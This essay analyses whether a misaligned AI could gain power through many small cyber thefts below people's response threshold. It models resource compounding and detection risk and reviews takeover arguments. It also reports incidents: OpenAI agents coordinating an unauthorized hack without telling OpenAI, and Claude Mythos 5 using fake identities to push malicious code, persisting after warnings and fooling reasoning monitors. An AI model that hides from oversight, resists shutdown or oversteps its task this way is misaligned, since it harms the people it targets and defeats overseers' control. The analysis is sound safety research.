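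It is less clear that the United States has the people to do more. CSIS's *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?* notes that the strategy doesn't match resources to its goals. Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short* doubts that Cyber Command can support a war while stepping up separate campaigns against hackers. Rudd told the Senate that his forces were ready but "insufficiently scaled for the threat environment".

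The Pentagon was due to follow with its own strategy, its first since 2023. Defense One reported that officials expected to release it in the week of September 8, along with a plan containing about nine initiatives and 34 lines of effort. It is unclear whether they did. Sutton spoke about the Pentagon's cyber priorities on September 22, and Otto's account of the speech doesn't mention a published strategy.

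In that speech, Sutton said the military now uses cyber operations for more than countering other hackers, and described using them to deny an enemy data before a physical attack. Pentagon officials have cited operations in Venezuela and Iran as examples. Trump said a cyberattack caused the power cuts during the capture of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, though experts told CyberScoop that the physical attacks could explain the outages. Using cyber operations to support physical attacks fits the role Gartzke expected. It may also leave fewer people for the continuous campaigns the persistence theorists recommend.

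On August 12 Trump signed a memorandum creating a program that lets American companies break into, disrupt or destroy the computers of foreign criminal groups. Cooper and Chertoff explain that the program is closer to ordinary defense contracting than to letting victims take revenge. The government must vet each company, approve each operation in writing and supervise it closely, and it may require a deposit of at least $1 million that the company loses if it breaks the rules. Program directors can't approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would amount to a use of force under international law.

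The program doesn't authorize attacks on foreign governments, so North Korea's state hackers should be off limits. But the memorandum excludes only groups that are part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under its direction, and officials must assume that a group has no state connection unless clear intelligence shows one. An American contractor could therefore legitimately target a Russian gang that sometimes works for Russian intelligence, and the Russian government might not see the attack as law enforcement.

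The Justice and Homeland Security departments had until October 11 to write the detailed procedures, which must include a way for agencies to check that one operation won't ruin another. Providing such a check was much of what the 2012 directive did before the first Trump administration rescinded it.

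## The case that an AI could gain power by small cyber operations

In the campaigns described so far, human officials chose the goals, and engineers, commanders or money launderers used the results. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might run such a campaign for itself. It could follow a threshold strategy, making many small gains, none serious enough to provoke a decisive response.

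The threshold that matters for an AI is the point at which the people who could stop it agree to do so, for instance by shutting down every copy they can find. This differs from the level of armed attack, and no treaty or handbook defines it.

### Why a patient AI might stay small

Money and computers help with almost any aim, so an AI could have a reason to gather them even if it had no interest in power for its own sake. It would also have a reason to avoid attention, because its developers could retrain it or switch it off. An open bid for control would unite nearly everyone against it, and if the bid failed, it might not get another chance.

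Small thefts would attract much less attention because they are already so common. An employee who adds ten dollars to every expense claim may go unnoticed for years, while one who empties the company's bank account will be reported to the police that day. A company that loses some money or data to an AI would probably blame a criminal gang, reset its passwords and call its insurer. Even if somebody traced the theft to an AI, the loss might look too small to justify switching off a system that thousands of businesses relied on. Kello criticizes Western governments for judging each hostile act separately and so rarely punishing any, and the same criticism would apply to companies and AI developers.

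The AI wouldn't have to coerce anyone to do this. Persistence theorists would call it exploitation, so the skeptics' best evidence, that hacking rarely wins concessions, wouldn't count against it.

### What it could accumulate

An AI could try to build up at least five kinds of resources, and each could help it get more of the others.

| Resource | What it could bring | How the AI could lose it |
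|---|---|---|
| Money | Rented computers, paid human help | Investigators freeze it |
| Computing power | More copies of the AI, working at once | The owner notices and cuts it off |
| Access to networks | Information, money, computing power | The victim finds the intruder |
| Information | Further access, warning of what defenders know | It goes out of date |
| Influence | Favorable rules, people who help or look away | Someone exposes who is behind it |

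Influence is probably the hardest of these to get by hacking, given how uncertain the political effects of leaks have been. Computing power is the most important, because an AI can use it to run more copies of itself as workers. A government that steals money to expand its hacking force has to recruit and train people, which takes years. An AI could start a copy as soon as it had a computer able to run one, and the copy would have the same skills from the start.

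Lohn (2025) argues in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that as long as AI takes a lot of computing to run, the number of machines any attacker controls could determine how many AI agents it can use, and how fast and capable they are. Stolen computing power might therefore help an attacker carry out the next theft, which a stolen aircraft design doesn't do.

### When the gains would compound

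In the stock model used earlier, an advantage keeps growing if reinvestment (r) exceeds the monthly loss (d), and levels off if the loss is larger. None of the older cases of state theft showed compounding gains, and the argument about AI depends on the claim that software could produce them.

An AI could have a higher r than a state, because it can work all night and use what it gains to run more copies of itself with hardly any delay. Its d may also be high, since companies and governments would hunt for the copies and close their accounts. The table compares a slow campaign by a state with two campaigns by an AI. The numbers are again invented. Each campaign has a monthly gain (g) of 1 and a stock that starts at zero.

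| Campaign | Loss (d) | Reinvestment (r) | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 5% | 3% | 10.8 | 35.1 | 45.6 | 50 |
| AI, weaker defenses | 20% | 25% | 15.9 | 353.6 | 6,958 | None |
| AI, stronger defenses | 30% | 25% | 9.2 | 19.1 | 20.0 | 20 |

In the second row, the AI loses 20 percent of its stock every month, four times the state's rate, and still has about 150 times as much as the state after ten years. So an AI wouldn't need to hide especially well if it replaced its losses quickly. But if defenders raise its monthly loss to 30 percent, its stock never exceeds 20. The model shows what the argument requires, but not whether an AI could achieve it, because nobody knows what d and r would be for a real AI.

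Compounding also makes it harder to keep operations small. By the end of the tenth year, the AI in the second row would be gaining more than 1,600 units a month, compared with 1 in the first month. Its operations would have to become much larger or more numerous, and either change could alert people. A defender of the argument can reply that the growth needn't last ten years, only until people could no longer organize a response that would work. By then the AI might also get most of its income lawfully and have less to hide.

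The model assumes that losses arrive steadily, too. A single shutdown that removed most of the copies at once would be a different matter.

### Christiano on influence-seeking systems

The idea that people could lose control of AI gradually predates the current evidence. Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, set out two versions in *What failure looks like* (2019). He thought failure would probably not match the usual image of a malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage.

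Christiano's first version, which he called "going out with a whimper", does not require any AI to seek power. Machine learning is good at improving whatever people can measure, such as the number of reported crimes, and less good at improving what they want, such as fewer crimes. As AI takes over more of society's decisions, the gap between the two could widen until people can no longer control society's direction.

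The second version is closer to a threshold strategy. Training might accidentally produce systems that try to expand their own influence. This could happen because many different goals would lead systems to do this, and because such systems would perform well on tests in order to be used. At first they would gain influence by being helpful. Eventually people would depend on them so much that they couldn't recover if many of the systems failed or turned against their users at once. Christiano expected the breakdown to come at a time of stress, such as a serious cyberattack.

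This explains how slow accumulation under the threshold strategy could end in a sudden loss of control, which the stock model does not explain. But the AI systems Christiano describes get most of their influence from people who give it willingly, and hacking plays little part, except perhaps as the shock at the end. An AI already trusted to run payments and power plants would have much less need to break into them, so small cyber operations may not be the easiest gradual route to power.

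### Kulveit and colleagues on losing control without an enemy

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) goes further, arguing that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI ever schemed against anyone or hacked anything.

The argument starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. About 60 percent of US economic output goes to labor, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent. Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. If companies replace workers with cheaper and better AI, most of the money will no longer go to workers, and they will have less say over what the economy produces.

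The effects could then spread from one part of society to another. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens think. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of that money on lobbying and changing public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people. A firm that insists on close human oversight may lose business to a competitor that doesn't. People might stay rich for a long time while this happened, since they could still own shares or receive government payments. Rising prosperity could therefore hide the shift.

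The loss of power that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes could happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked and every computer were perfectly secure, so evidence about cyber campaigns can't confirm or refute the paper. Its argument resembles the one about hacking, in that small changes feed one another and no single change seems worth a crisis. But people in the paper's scenario give their power away rather than having it taken through a threshold strategy.

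The two processes could still occur together. If a business gives AI agents control of its accounts and network, a misaligned agent has less left to steal, and employees who no longer understand their own systems are less likely to notice something wrong. In the model, this would raise g and lower d.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario, notes that such accounts assume AI will keep progressing without interruption. A threshold strategy depends less on that assumption, because an AI whose abilities never improved could keep stealing, although defenders against it would presumably get better in the meantime.

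### Does AI help attackers who persist?

Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, came closest to asking how AI would affect persistence itself. He collected 18 arguments about whether hacking favors the attacker or the defender and added 48 claims about the nature of cyber conflict that Healey and two colleagues had assembled. He then considered how advances in AI would change each one. The last of the 48 claims is that cyberspace gives an advantage to those who operate persistently, and he quotes the persistence theorists for it.

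Lohn expects spies to want information as much as before, so they will keep operating. But an attacker that can use AI to break in quickly whenever it likes has less reason to stay inside a network for years in case it needs access later, as Volt Typhoon does. Lohn points out that an attacker that comes and goes frequently is still engaging persistently. If useful software flaws become scarce, an attacker might save them for later, but he thinks it's more likely to use them quickly, for fear that somebody else will find the same flaws.

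AI could also make persistence less worthwhile. If defenders used AI to expel intruders quickly, and intruders needed a lot of time or money to set up again, attackers could have access for a smaller share of the time, even if both sides acted faster.

Several of his other findings bear on the two rates in the model. AI attackers wouldn't get tired or discouraged by failure, so they would eventually find gaps that a human team would have given up looking for. But each failed attempt gives defenders a chance to disrupt the attacker's equipment and warn others. AI could speed up making new tools, but not necessarily creating accounts and identities that look legitimate, and companies could slow that down further by checking who their customers are. Defenders can also run the most capable AI they can afford on their own machines, while an intruder is often limited to AI it can use without being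 noticed.

Lohn is less reassuring about whether anyone would respond to small attacks. He writes that AI could make them so common that no single one seemed noteworthy, even though their combined effect was significant. He mentions "gradual democratic backsliding" as a catastrophe that many small attacks could lead to. But he also thinks analysts would react to the volume by paying more attention to overall trends, as they did with ransomware. That would hurt a threshold strategy, which works best when people look at each incident separately. The campaign as a whole may also cross the threshold, since Lohn adds that enough ordinary attacks might lead a country to respond with military force, even if none of them was worse than today's attacks.

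He concludes that there is no single answer to whether AI favors attack or defense, and calls his individual judgments preliminary. He also treats AI mainly as a tool of states, criminals and terrorists. An AI acting for itself would face the same defenses without a country to shelter it.

### A campaign that AI mostly carried out

In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, discovered that hackers were using Claude to spy on about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group backed by the Chinese state. The hackers got Claude to cooperate by pretending to work for security firms testing their clients' defenses.

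Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It surveyed networks, found weaknesses, broke in, and sorted the stolen data by how useful it might be for intelligence. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Claude could also keep track of an operation over several days, and it left notes so that people could resume the work after a break.

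The humans' part was small but important. They chose the targets, decided whether Claude could move from studying a network to attacking it, and approved the final choice of data to steal. They apparently also passed some of the access to other teams for longer operations. Humans had therefore set the campaign's purpose and would decide what to do with the information.

Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so the hackers had to check everything. Anthropic closed the accounts over about ten days as it found them.

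The case is good evidence that AI can do much of the work of a cyber campaign against many targets at once. It also weakens Gartzke's point that someone has to make sense of stolen files, because Claude did some of that itself. It isn't evidence of an AI pursuing a threshold strategy, because Claude followed instructions and there is no sign that it kept anything for its own use or used its gains to grow further. The hackers also depended on a company that could cut them off, whereas a misaligned AI would need computers that its developers didn't control.

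In a 2026 incident, AI came closer to acting on its own initiative. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined how OpenAI's agents used an unauthorized message board over several days to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the agents often recognized that hacking a real company wasn't part of their assignment, but most carried on. None of the roughly 1,200 agents told OpenAI. One reasoned that the task was otherwise impossible and that its peers were doing it too.

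This makes it harder to argue that AI agents would never run an operation together without a human in charge. But these agents seem to have been trying to complete an assigned task, and a few days of hacking for that purpose is very different from years of patiently accumulating power.

### What a 27-hour time horizon means

The best-known measure of how much AI can do without help comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's "time horizon" is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks. The figure has been doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued for another year, it would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working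 weeks.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon describes how difficult a task is, and that AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A horizon of 27 hours therefore doesn't mean that a model can work unsupervised for 27 hours. The paper adds that solving a thousand one-hour math problems isn't a thousand-hour task, because many people or many copies of an AI could share the work.

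That distinction helps the threshold strategy in one respect. If a campaign consists of a thousand separate small thefts, the AI needs only to be able to carry out one of them and to have enough copies to do the rest. Models with time horizons well short of a year could then take part in a campaign that lasts for years.

But the campaign as a whole is a long task. Running it means deciding which gains are worth keeping and noticing when defenders start to connect the incidents, and each choice depends on what happened before. METR's example of a truly long task is fixing a complicated program in which every repair reveals a new problem, and a patient campaign against people who fight back would be at least as complex.

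Reliability also matters more in a campaign than in a test. If a plan needed ten 27-hour tasks to succeed in a row, and the AI had a 50% chance at each, the plan would work about once in a thousand tries. The AI would do much better if it could repeat failed steps, but in a secret campaign every failure might leave evidence.

The horizons are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under different assumptions. However, a systematic error in the estimates of how long people take to do the tasks could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would turn 27 hours into 12 or 62.

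METR's tasks are also neater than most real work, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This problem may be smaller for hacking than for office work, because a computer can check whether a password works, although there is no such check for choosing what to steal and when to stop.

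METR's recent tests suggest that models are weakest at judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task has much to do with hacking, but a threshold strategy would depend on a similar ability to judge well without quick feedback. An AI that misjudged how much people would tolerate might learn of its mistake only when they began shutting it down.

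## Where the comparison between states and an AI breaks down

The FBI has publicly blamed North Korea for the Bybit and Binance thefts, but the country's government is still in power and nobody has attacked it in response. An AI that stole a tiny fraction as much from its developer's customers might be shut down within a week.

### Why states can afford to be caught

States survive exposure because they have territory, armies and legal standing. The United States charged six Russian officers over NotPetya, but American police can't make arrests in Moscow. A victim considering a harsher response has to weigh the risk of war, which also helps keep rivals within the limits of agreed competition. A state can therefore treat getting caught as an ordinary consequence of spying.

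An AI starts with none of this protection. It runs on someone else's computers, and the owner can turn it off without risking a war. The developer can also retrain it, which might remove the aims that led it to hack.

Keeping each theft small may not protect an AI from being shut down. When China copies a few files, the United States has little reason to respond drastically, because the harm is small. But an employer who finds that his bookkeeper stole ten dollars will probably fire her, because he can no longer trust her with the rest of his money. Operators might similarly shut down an AI over a trivial theft if it showed that the AI was working against them. The threshold for a drastic response to an AI is therefore close to detection, far below armed attack.

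Operators can also investigate an AI in ways that no country can investigate a foreign spy service. They often keep transcripts, which record what the AI wrote and did. After finding that its Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during tests, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for similar cases. Investigators can also change one fact in the middle of a task, rerun the model from that point and see whether it acts differently. Because copies of a model are nearly identical, one copy's behavior is evidence about all of them. Much of this advantage disappears if the AI runs on computers its developer doesn't control, because the developer has no transcripts to search.

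### A lead over rivals is not control

A state that hacks its rivals usually wants a modest advantage over them. It can benefit from partial success, stop whenever it likes and keep much of what it gained. An AI seeking control over humanity would need to reach the point where people could no longer switch it off or correct it, and getting halfway might gain it nothing. In the stock model, a campaign that levels off at 50 is a success for a state whose rival levels off at 45, but a failure for an AI that needs 1,000.

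Small gains may therefore never be enough without a decisive step at the end. A tenant who secretly copies one key a month will eventually be able to open every door, but he doesn't control the building until he changes the locks, which the owner will notice. An AI with plenty of money and computers might similarly have to disable its opponents, or make itself impossible to remove, in one move. Its small operations would then be preparation for that move, much as Volt Typhoon's access may be preparation for a war.

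This objection depends on the AI's goal. An AI that only wanted to keep a single copy of itself running might be able to do so with a modest amount of stolen money. The loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe also requires no decisive step, but it doesn't depend on hacking.

### The risk of discovery also accumulates

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose each operation independently has a 1 percent chance of exposing the AI to people who would stop it. The chance that the AI remains undiscovered after n operations is then 0.99^n, which is about 37 percent after 100 operations and 5 percent after 300.

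The table gives the chance of remaining undiscovered under this assumption and two others.

| Chance of discovery per operation | After 100 operations | After 300 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 1% | 37% | 5% | 0.004% |
| Either 0% or 2% throughout, equally likely | 57% | 50% | 50% |

A campaign of a thousand small thefts has at least an even chance of going unnoticed only if the risk of detection is below about 0.07 percent per theft. A hundred thefts with a 1 percent risk each are as likely to expose the AI as one large theft with a 63 percent risk. Splitting a large theft into small ones is therefore safer only if it reduces the risk of each theft by enough to offset their number.

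Independence is the most doubtful assumption, and relaxing it can help or hurt the AI. In the last row of the table, the AI is equally likely to face defenders who never notice an operation or defenders who notice 2 percent of them. The average risk is still 1 percent per operation, but the AI's chance of lasting through 300 operations rises from 5 percent to 50 percent because it might be facing the defenders who never notice.

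On the other hand, one discovery can expose many operations at once. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. This prompted Anthropic to review its own records, where it found three break-ins by Claude models, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January.

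The January case supports both sides. It went unnoticed for about seven months, even though the developer had the records and the model didn't try to hide what it had done. But it shows that an operation can still be discovered long after it ends. Such a discovery could end an AI's campaign, whereas a state is usually just embarrassed when an old break-in is found.

### The UK test of Claude Mythos 5

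In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, caught a model attacking a real software project. It was testing how well seven models could hack by asking them to find protected data in a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left the internet connected and turned off the filters that normally block hacking. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, models took unauthorized action against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those runs to the company's own model, Claude Mythos 5.

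In the worst run, the instructions mistakenly put the intended solution off limits. Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods, then tried to go through a GitHub project whose developers had no connection to the test. It submitted malicious code and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that an outside developer examined the code and warned that it was malicious, but Mythos 5 kept going. When a reviewer pointed out problems, it called them an "honest mistake" and tried to add the code again. The maintainer never accepted the code, and the run ended only when the model used up its allowance of text. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

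UK AISI's security staff discovered the attack indirectly on July 28, when they noticed data leaving through an anonymity network that Mythos 5 had used to get around restrictions on GitHub. The team began reviewing the model's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour, but the behavior had started on July 25. General network monitoring raised the alarm because nothing was monitoring the models themselves. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

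One alert about one system led AISI to all ten runs. Some of the runs were connected because one agent had left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. Cooperation between copies could make an AI's campaign more effective, but it also leaves links that investigators can follow.

### What the replays showed

AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis on October 23. Anthropic had replayed the run many times without real internet access, and Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) gives the results. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of replays that started from early points, but in only 13 percent when Anthropic edited its earlier reasoning to note that real people might be harmed. Once the attack was well under way, the model stopped on its own in 2 percent of replays, or 5 percent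 if the transcript made clear that the developers were real. Anthropic suggests that a kind of "momentum" may be responsible.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which AISI edited the summary that Mythos 5 worked from, adding up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With all 16, the model still continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. Yet when they asked it directly, it usually said the attack would harm a real person. They suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model settles on whatever conclusion lets it finish the task.

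Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, though GPT-6 Astra usually stated that its surroundings were fake. No other model exceeded 8 percent, and Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.1, tried in 0.3 percent. The newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested, so the researchers can't tell whether those models are better behaved or just better at recognizing a test.

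That uncertainty matters for a threshold strategy, since an AI that behaved well only when it suspected a test would be harder to catch beforehand. But Mythos 5 was trying to complete a task that AISI had given it, and there is no sign that it was saving anything for later, so the incident isn't evidence of long-term planning. An AI running a patient campaign below people's threshold should also back off when somebody notices, and Mythos 5 hardly ever did. A more careful AI might have been harder to catch, so AISI's quick success doesn't show how well people would do against one.

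### When an AI could survive discovery

Discovering an AI's campaign wouldn't end it if copies of the AI survived. Copies could survive if the AI had already spread to computers its developer couldn't reach, or if the developer had published the model for anyone to download. A model that existed only in one company's data centers would be much easier to remove.

Even if some copies survived, the AI would have suffered a serious setback. In the stock model's example of an AI facing weaker defenses, reinvestment exceeded losses by 5 percent of the stock each month. At that rate, an AI that lost 90 percent of a large stock would need almost four years to recover. Defenders would also now know what to look for, and if they pushed its monthly losses above its reinvestment, it would not recover.

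People might also discover what an AI was doing and let it carry on. The aftermath of the 2026 incidents partly supports this. In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, largely because the models had kept writing that they were in a simulation. On September 1, it released Mythos 5.1, which was better at hacking overall than any model it had released before. The *System Card* (2026) for that release raises the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Later that month, Anthropic admitted that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written.

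So the discovery of serious misbehavior didn't stop the release of a more capable model, but it did lead Anthropic to add tests for this kind of behavior, tighten its monitoring and expand the training meant to prevent it. Bot Mutiny reports that AISI has committed to running such tests without internet access until it has stronger controls. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI also searched about 40,000 old transcripts. If a developer replaces a misaligned model with one that has different aims, the old model's campaign ends even though nobody shut the model down in alarm.

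A mild response is most likely when the harm is small, there is an innocent explanation and many customers depend on the system. All three were at least partly true here. The innocent explanation would be much harder to believe if transcripts showed an AI hiding money for its own use.

Victims may also blame people for what an AI did. The maintainer on GitHub could refuse the malicious code without knowing who or what had written it, and AISI's staff traced it to Mythos 5. Misattribution therefore helps an AI most when it is running where its operators can't see it. Even then, it would have the problems of a criminal gang, and the police do disrupt gangs, as they did with LockBit. But the police would be looking for a few people and their servers, not for every copy of a model.

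Operators can be fooled as well. Mythos 5 once uploaded malicious software to a public code library, and Anthropic later used the incident to test monitors that read a model's reasoning. The monitors would have missed the upload, because the model's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. Anthropic's newer live monitors caught such behavior reliably. Access to an AI's written reasoning gives operators an advantage over it only if somebody checks the reasoning against what the AI did.

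Finally, a company or government might protect an AI that it profits from. A company could play down an incident to save its business. The companies in the 2026 incidents disclosed them, but nobody knows how many incidents companies have kept quiet. A government could shelter an AI whose thefts served its interests, as some governments tolerate criminal hackers. The AI would then have much of the protection from punishment that states have, since a foreign victim would have to worry about a territory and an army. This would last only as long as the protector benefited and didn't feel threatened. An AI seeking control over everyone would eventually threaten its protector, which would be best placed to see what the AI was doing and shut it down.

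### What would favor a gradual or a sudden route

The number of small incidents is a poor guide to which route is more likely. An AI preparing a single decisive move would have good reason to behave perfectly until then, so a year with few incidents would be equally consistent with a safe AI and one waiting to act. Frequent incidents may only show, like those of 2026, that models are reckless in completing their tasks.

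Evidence about retention would be more useful. If investigators found copies of a model that had been paying for their own computers for six months without its developer's knowledge, the gradual route would look much more plausible. It would look less plausible if investigators kept finding such copies within days and each discovery quickly led them to the rest.

Researchers could use replays to test whether a model has the judgment that a gradual campaign needs. They could check whether it stops when somebody becomes suspicious and starts again once the suspicion has passed. A model that did both without being told to would be much more worrying than Mythos 5, which attacked more stubbornly but also more visibly.

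What a misaligned AI could gain from repeated violations also depends on how developers respond. If they kept a system running after a third or fourth deliberate theft because customers depended on it, an AI could get away with far more than the bookkeeper could. If they usually withdrew the model after the first theft, a misaligned AI would do better to wait and act once.

How quickly AI gets better at hiding could also affect which route is more likely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies partly on the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and it acknowledges that these capabilities might change suddenly with scale. If the improvement is gradual, people should see clumsy attempts at concealment first and have time to respond. A sudden improvement would remove that warning and make it easier for an AI to prepare a decisive move unseen. The sudden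 route would also be more likely if companies and governments gave AI systems direct control of payments, weapons or power grids.
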